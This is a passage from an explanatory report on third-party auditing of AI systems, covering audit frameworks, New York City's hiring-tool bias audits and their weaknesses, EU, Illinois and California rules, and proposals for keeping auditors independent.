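3. It meets the baseline, but there is no evidence that it meets best practice.
4. It meets best practice.

The first grade resembles an accountant's disclaimer and usefully records a company's refusal to cooperate. However, all ratings in the matrix carry equal weight, which makes the matrix easier to use but means that a badly chosen test set counts as no more serious than a poor fit with office routines.

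In the first trial, Kim and colleagues interviewed four employees of a large private company about a tool for labelling business documents, which the company had already abandoned. They learned that leaders had pushed for the tool largely to show that they were doing something with AI. Nobody had properly consulted the intended users, and one designer described the result as "building something that no one was asking for". Testing the model would not have revealed this fault, because it lay in the decision to build the tool.

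The second trial concerned a tool, still in testing, to help a public agency allocate housing assistance. The researchers interviewed seven people. One user wanted to know how the tool would affect people who needed housing, but could not get concrete information about this. The same user struggled with some of the interview questions and doubted that people in need of housing would understand them at all. Both projects had lost some knowledge when staff left. Kim and colleagues conclude that an organisation with a small budget should bring in outsiders while it is still deciding whether to build anything.

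They also showed the process to six experts, who mostly found it comprehensive and easy to learn. One thought it was less suitable for general-purpose AI. Another, a lawyer at a large car company, could not imagine any previous employer agreeing to such scrutiny by outsiders.

These trials provide some evidence that the interviews reveal real problems. They provide almost no evidence about the other half of the method, checking outcomes directly, because the researchers did not collect the systems' data, performance results or documentation. The researchers also revised the materials during the trials, and members of the team that designed the process ran them. Nobody has yet followed an organisation for long enough to see whether its systems improve.

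### The frameworks compared

An employer who applies any of these frameworks still has to decide how many suitable applicants its ranking model may wrongly reject.

| Framework | Object | Criteria | Evidence | Access | Auditor | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMACTR | A product before launch | The company's own principles | Developers' records, interviews, tests | Full | The company's own staff | Internal report and repair plan |
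| Life-cycle framework | An algorithm at each stage of development | Performance and robustness, bias, explainability, privacy | Measurements and documents | Seven levels, from documents to everything | Internal or external | Statement of whether it meets a given standard |
| AMLAS | A learned component and the system around it | Safety requirements based on possible accidents | Tests on hidden data, proofs, development log | Full | Developers and safety engineers, whose argument an outsider can check | Safety case |
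| Criterion audit (Lam and colleagues) | An algorithmic system | Public criteria based on a law or standard | The company's own tests and documents, which the auditor verifies | Documents and staff; the model too in a direct assessment | Independent firm | Public opinion and certificate |
| National audit offices' catalogue | A government AI system and the project behind it | Law, IT controls, good practice | Documents, data, code, interviews | The agency's records, staff and systems | National audit office | Public report with recommendations |
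| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation's management system | The standard | Records and interviews | Records and staff | Accredited certifier | Three-year certificate |
| AI Assurance Levels (Brundage and colleagues) | A frontier AI company; mainly one system at the first level | The company's policies, regulations, industry practice | Tests, records, interviews; continuous monitoring at higher levels | From queries alone to everything | One outside organisation, or several at higher levels | Report with a stated level of assurance |
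| Prototype (Kim and colleagues) | An AI system and the people around it | Maturity matrix | Interviews, data, code, documents | Staff and project files | Outside experts | One of four grades, with recommendations |

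## Audits required by law, and who may carry them out

The law doesn't require audits for most AI systems, so a company can ignore all of these frameworks unless a customer demands an audit. The main exceptions are hiring tools in New York City, the largest online platforms and a few kinds of high-risk AI product in the European Union, and, from 2028, the biggest AI developers operating in Illinois.

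### New York City's impact ratio

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, was the first law to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. An employer in the city may not use an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool.

Most of the audit is one calculation. The city's rules, which AGORA's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* reproduces, tell the auditor to find the share of applicants that the tool selects from each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. Dividing a group's selection rate by that of the most selected group gives its impact ratio. If a tool selects 40 of 100 men and 12 of 40 women, the ratio for women is:

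(12 ÷ 40) ÷ (40 ÷ 100) = 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75

American enforcement agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring practice puts a group at a disadvantage. But 40 women are not many, and luck might explain the result. The usual way to check is to calculate the standard error of the ratio's logarithm:

√(1/12 − 1/40 + 1/40 − 1/100) ≈ 0.27

Dividing and multiplying 0.75 by e^(1.96 × 0.27), which is about 1.7, gives a 95% interval of about 0.44 to 1.28. The tool might select women at less than half the rate of men, or it might favour women. With ten times as many applicants and the same selection rates, the interval would be about 0.63 to 0.89. The auditor could then be fairly sure that the tool selects women less often than men, but not that the true ratio is below 0.8. The city's rules do not require an interval, so an employer can publish 0.75 or 0.85 without indicating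 how uncertain the figure is.

For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. This comparison can miss the problem described earlier, in which two groups have the same average score but one group's scores are closer together. If half of the men and half of the women score above the median, the published ratio is 1. But 20 of 100 men and 8 of 100 women might pass the employer's cut-off score of 0.80, a ratio of 0.4.

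The law doesn't cover age or disability, and it sets no minimum ratio that a tool must meet to pass. Auditors may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. Cen and Alur point out that auditors may also decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, and that an employer can exclude particular periods from the data if it discloses this.

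### What employers published

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for these audits in the autumn of 2023. They searched as a job seeker would, spending up to half an hour on each employer, and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants.

These numbers are low, but they don't show how many employers broke the law. The law applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use the same model and only one would need an audit. Each employer decides whether its own use meets these conditions. An employer with no report on its website might use no such tool, might have decided that the law doesn't apply, or might be hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Of the 26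 employers that answered their follow-up questions, 23 said that the law did not apply to them.

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that employers published were below 0.8, but Wright and colleagues suspect that employers withheld worse ones. In interviews for a companion study, several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it, and people in the industry thought that many tools on the market, perhaps most, had ratios below 0.8. Employers have a good reason to withhold bad results, because the maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, whereas a published ratio of 0.6 could become evidence in a much more expensive discrimination case.

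Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected all the audits they could find up to November 2024, a total of 116 in 44 reports. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This differs less from the earlier result than it appears to, because one audit can contain dozens of ratios and is counted here if any of them is below 0.8.

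In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and in several the applicants with unknown details far outnumbered the rest. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could change the impact ratios. Suppose the tool in the example above had also assessed 20 people whose sex nobody recorded, and all of them were women. If it rejected all 20, the women's selection rate would be 12 out of 60, or 20%. If it selected all 20, the rate would be 32 out of 60, or 53%. The impact ratio could be anything from 0.5 to 1.33. On this assumption, which they acknowledge is extreme, 70% of the ratios they could check might be below 0.8. If the applicants with unknown details have the same mix of groups as the others, the figure falls to 28%.

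Some audits contained almost no information about the tool. An employer without enough past data may use test data instead, and 16% of the reports did. At least one auditor used a random number generator to produce the applicants' scores. Because the tool played no part in producing those scores, it would get a good result however biased it was. An employer can also rely on data from other companies that use the same tool, and readers often could not tell how much of the data, if any, came from the employer named on the report.

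### An audit of the enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how well the city enforces the law, which DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises. The responsible city department had found one problem in 32 published bias audits, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32. The department depends on complaints from the public, but 75% of the auditors' calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools never reached it. Its staff had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", and the department agreed to carry out most of the recommendations.

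This was a conventional process audit, the kind NASA has checklists for, and it produced clearer findings than most of the bias audits. The auditors could compare the department's work with its written procedures and repeat the work themselves.

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) says the law's scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that future laws require employers to submit audits to a public register, keep old audits online, and give each tool's version number and the dates of the data. They had noticed employers and auditors overwriting old audits by posting new ones at the same web address. The recommended changes would make audits easier to check, but an employer could still decide that the law doesn't cover its tool.

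### Self-assessment under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act classes hiring tools as high-risk, and providers must complete a conformity assessment before selling them. For hiring tools, the provider does the assessment itself. It checks its quality management, technical documentation and design process against the Act's requirements, then signs a declaration. This resembles the internal audits of SMACTR, except that the Act does not require the people who check the product to be separate from the people who built it.

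Outside assessment is the exception, required mainly for products such as medical devices that already need an outside check under other EU laws, and for some biometric systems if the provider has not fully applied the official European standards. The assessor is a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has approved. A provider that substantially changes its system needs a new assessment unless it described the change in the original one, an arrangement similar to the American change control plans for medical devices.

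These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. The European Parliament and the member states both backed new dates of December 2027 for hiring tools and similar systems, and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

### Yearly audits of large platforms

The audits required by Article 37 of the Digital Services Act are much closer to financial audits. Every platform or search engine under the Act's strictest rules must pay for a yearly audit by an independent organisation. The auditor must not have sold the platform other services on the same subject in the previous 12 months, must not audit it for more than ten years in a row, and must not accept a fee that depends on the result. If the audit finds failures, the platform must state what it will do about them or explain why it will not follow the auditor's recommendations.

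The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, written before the detailed audit rules were settled, objected that auditors would only confirm that a platform had assessed its own risks and that its countermeasures matched its findings. The Commission's later rules require more of auditors, including a judgement on whether the platform identified its risks diligently. But the law sets no numerical threshold for acceptable harm to elections or children, so auditors still have to make many of these judgements without one.

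The first reports came out in late 2024, most of them from large accounting firms. Some auditors declined to reach a conclusion on duties that the Commission was already investigating. Private auditors understandably don't want to contradict the regulator, but this leaves readers with the least information about the parts of the platform that concerned the regulator.

### Illinois orders an audit

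On 6 July 2026 the governor of Illinois signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315). California and New York already required the largest AI developers to publish safety information. Illinois went further by requiring developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

The Illinois law applies to developers of the most capable models if their revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. Each developer must publish a framework, updated every year, that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, protects its systems and governs itself. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the law takes effect in January 2027, but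 the duties to have a framework and an audit begin a year later.

Because the developer writes the framework, the auditor will judge the developer partly against its own promises. A developer that promises to test every model for dangerous hacking skills can fail the audit by skipping a test, while one that promises only to "consider" such tests would be very hard to fail. The same weakness allowed forensic laboratories to comply with the DNA standard ASB 018 without achieving its purpose.

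The penalties are also modest. A summary by the software distributor Carahsoft gives a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and only the state's attorney general can impose them through the courts. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of that revenue. Brundage and colleagues estimated that even a moderately thorough audit of a frontier company would cost at least $1 million. The fine alone gives large companies little reason to obey the law, though most would probably rather obey it than be known for breaking it.

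Davis Wright Tremaine expects the similar laws in California, New York and Illinois to work as a national standard, because developers offer the same models everywhere. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI has endorsed this approach and calls it "reverse federalism". If they do, an audit for Illinois would give people in other states some assurance too.

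### California and Virginia start with the auditors

The law's other difficulty is finding someone to do the audits. *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Bramwell, 2026) presents a newspaper column complaining that the law "describes a profession that does not exist".

California's two laws, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, cover the people and organisations that audit AI. SB 813 creates a framework for independent verification organisations, outside bodies that check AI systems. AB 1405 sets up a state register of AI auditors and standards for their independence, transparency and integrity (Fox-Sowell, 2026, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*). *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, a summary by the advocacy group Transparency Coalition, adds that a state agency will convene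 working groups to write the standards for verifiers, and that only registered auditors may offer or conduct AI audits.

The register's usefulness to customers depends on what an auditor must do to join it. If auditors only have to fill in a form, customers can use the register to find out who is in business but not who is competent. Virginia is considering a stricter option, licensing. Its HB 797 directs a legislative commission to study how the state could license independent AI auditors and to recommend a law, which legislators might take up in early 2027.

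Illinois requires audits, California has a register, and Virginia has a study of licensing. Together these cover most of what a working system needs, but no single state has all three. Illinois developers have until 2028 to find auditors, so California's standards could arrive in time to help them.

### Washington's accord

Members of Congress have proposed several bills on frontier AI, but Congress had not passed any of the major ones by early December 2026. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) includes federal bills, executive action and industry plans among the year's proposals for outside assessment.

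The federal arrangement is an accord between the White House and some of the largest AI companies, released on 29 September 2026. The companies are supposed to monitor risks, set up internal controls and bring in outside auditors or evaluators to assess whether the controls work. An independent committee of each company's board is meant to oversee the findings and the company's response to them.

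The accord does not define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest, as Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO*. A developer that hired the firm that helped design its controls, agreed on a narrow scope and received a favourable report would meet the same commitment as one that paid for months of hostile testing. Desai runs a company that sells accredited assurance and would gain from rules that keep out less qualified competitors, but the accord does leave these questions open.

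### What makes an auditor independent

New York's rules for hiring tools define an independent auditor. Auditors don't qualify if they helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, if the employer or the vendor employs them, or if they have a financial interest in either company. These conditions are sensible, but the employer still chooses and pays the auditor, so even an auditor who meets them can expect to lose the client after finding too many problems.

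An auditor's independence depends not only on ownership and employment but also on who selects the auditor, who pays it, who judges its competence, and who can stop it from speaking. Hardly any private AI auditors do well on all of these counts. National audit offices do, which is one reason the Netherlands Court of Audit could fail six of the nine government algorithms it audited.

The best evidence on how to select and pay auditors comes from pollution research cited by Wright and colleagues. In the Indian state of Gujarat, many factories have to hire an outside auditor to measure their emissions. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with 473 factories. About half hired their auditors in the usual way, and these auditors reported a suspicious number of readings just below the legal limit, although true emissions were typically higher. For the other factories,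 the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent engineers to repeat some of the measurements. Later they added a bonus for accuracy. Auditors under the new rules were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most. Repeating the measurements also worked because a second engineer with the same equipment can determine what the first reading should have been. The same approach would work for a bias audit under New York's rules, where a second auditor can recalculate the impact ratios from the same records. It would work less well for a judgement about whether a company's safety precautions are adequate.

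Accreditation is less developed. In 2022 the German Marshall Fund quoted an estimate by Rumman Chowdhury, then at Twitter, of only 10 to 20 reputable firms in the field. The number has presumably grown, but a buyer still has few ways to tell a good auditor from a bad one. Desai suggests minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships and independent review of auditors' work. Desai also doubts that either people who understand how models behave or people who know how to examine controls and records are automatically qualified to assess everything.

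### Evaluators with a desk at Anthropic

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay on 12 September 2026 urging the industry to slow the improvement of its models. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside frontier AI companies to verify a slowdown. At Anthropic, they would have access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams and the right to publish their findings.

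The proposal would give auditors very good access, to people as well as documents, which is what Maurice Chiodo says auditors need most. But Chiodo told Krywko that the proposal was "extremely naive". Auditors who have a badge and a desk and go for drinks with the staff on Fridays become friends with the people they are supposed to criticise. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

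American bank supervisors already work this way, and their record partly supports this objection. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to find out what had gone wrong with its supervision. Beim's 2009 report found that supervisors had been too deferential to the banks, and one interviewee said they had seen the capture begin within three weeks. The supervisors were public employees whom the banks could not dismiss, so a private evaluator would probably be under more pressure.

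Still, it would not obviously be better to stop basing the evaluators at the company. An evaluator who visits for two weeks a year makes fewer friends there, but also learns less and is easier to mislead. The company could instead rotate the evaluators regularly, have someone else pay them, and let a team that has never worked there review their conclusions.

The other dispute is over Anthropic's proposal to keep the right to remove information that is security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary, though not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Chiodo thinks that anyone who reserves such a right in a first proposal has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Edwards expects decisions about what to remove to be political and commercial rather than technical.

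Chiodo's position seems too strict, because some findings should not be public, such as a way to make a model give instructions for a biological weapon. But "proprietary" could cover nearly anything about how a model works, and under this proposal the company itself would decide what counts. The Digital Services Act has a better arrangement. A platform may remove confidential information from the published audit, but it must give regulators the complete version and its reasons for the removals, so someone outside the company can check what is missing.

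### How accountants became independent

Companies choose and pay their financial auditors too, and investors still rely on the results, but that reliance took a long time to develop. According to the German Marshall Fund, England first required financial audits in the mid-nineteenth century, when auditors had no organised profession, no uniform rules and no required training. Accountants began to organise and regulate themselves around 1900. Independent audits became standard for American public companies only in the 1930s, after the crash of 1929 led Congress to require them.

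The system has failed badly since. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and about $27 million for other work there, so it could have lost both fees by auditing honestly. Enron collapsed the next year in an accounting scandal, and Andersen collapsed soon after. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 then created a board to oversee and inspect auditors, banned auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, and moved the choice of auditor from management to a committee of independent directors.

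Financial auditors can also be liable to investors and other third parties if they miss serious misstatements, so a careless approval is risky even when the client is happy with it. The German Marshall Fund warns that as long as standards for AI auditors are unclear, liability could lead them to protect themselves by concluding very little, because they would not know what counts as a mistake.

The comparison with accounting supports outside audits of AI, but it is less encouraging about the Illinois timetable. Accountants had shared rules for what counts as profit, and it still took several scandals before lawmakers dealt with their conflicts of interest. AI auditors would have to develop their rules and their independence at the same time, within a few years.

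### Audit-washing

A weak audit can be worse than none, because it may lead people to trust a system more. The German Marshall Fund cites HireVue, which sells hiring software, as an example of audit-washing. HireVue advertised that its product had passed a civil rights audit, but critics questioned how independent the auditors were and how much they had examined. People had to sign a nondisclosure agreement to read the result.

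Gerchick and colleagues found more recent cases among New York's bias audits. One report used only test data and displayed every result in green, for "clear". A vendor wrote that its audit had ensured no bias of any kind influenced its screening, but the public version of the audit did not appear to give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor marked tools as having "passed" even when it did not know the race or sex of the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had given a failing result.

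A good audit can also turn into audit-washing if the company does nothing about it. In 2018 Facebook, now Meta, commissioned a civil rights audit, and the final report in 2020 was scathing. The auditors wrote that some of the company's decisions were significant setbacks for civil rights. The German Marshall Fund accepts that they were independent. But nothing obliged the company to follow their advice, and its chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, said that it would not make every change they called for. Facebook got credit for submitting to the audit and kept control over what came of it. (The audit concerned the company's policies more than its algorithms.)

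### A clearinghouse for auditors

Most remedies for audit-washing are meant to separate the auditor from the client. Ben Wagner and colleagues proposed auditing intermediaries, organisations independent of both governments and the audited companies, which would handle sensitive data and apply consistent standards. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) sets out a more detailed plan for the United States, in which a federal clearinghouse would accredit AI auditors against minimum standards, collect fees from the industry to fund the auditors, and assign an auditor to each audit.

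Today, a developer that needs its yearly audit for Illinois could look for an auditor likely to give a favourable opinion. Under this plan, it would apply to the clearinghouse, which would choose an accredited firm to do the audit. The firm could write a critical report without losing its next job. A very similar arrangement worked in Gujarat, and a shared fund might also help new firms enter the field, which has too few auditors.

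The Federation of American Scientists wants private auditors to do the work because, it argues, recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent of politics. But under its plan, a federal clearinghouse would decide who may audit and whom they audit, so an administration could still use the clearinghouse to protect or punish a particular company. Fixed accreditation rules and random assignment of auditors to companies would make this harder.

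The fees are also meant to be opt-in. Developers with the least to hide would probably be the most willing to join, while the others could keep choosing their own auditors. A state could prevent that by accepting only audits assigned by the clearinghouse, and Illinois still has a year to do so before its first audits are due.
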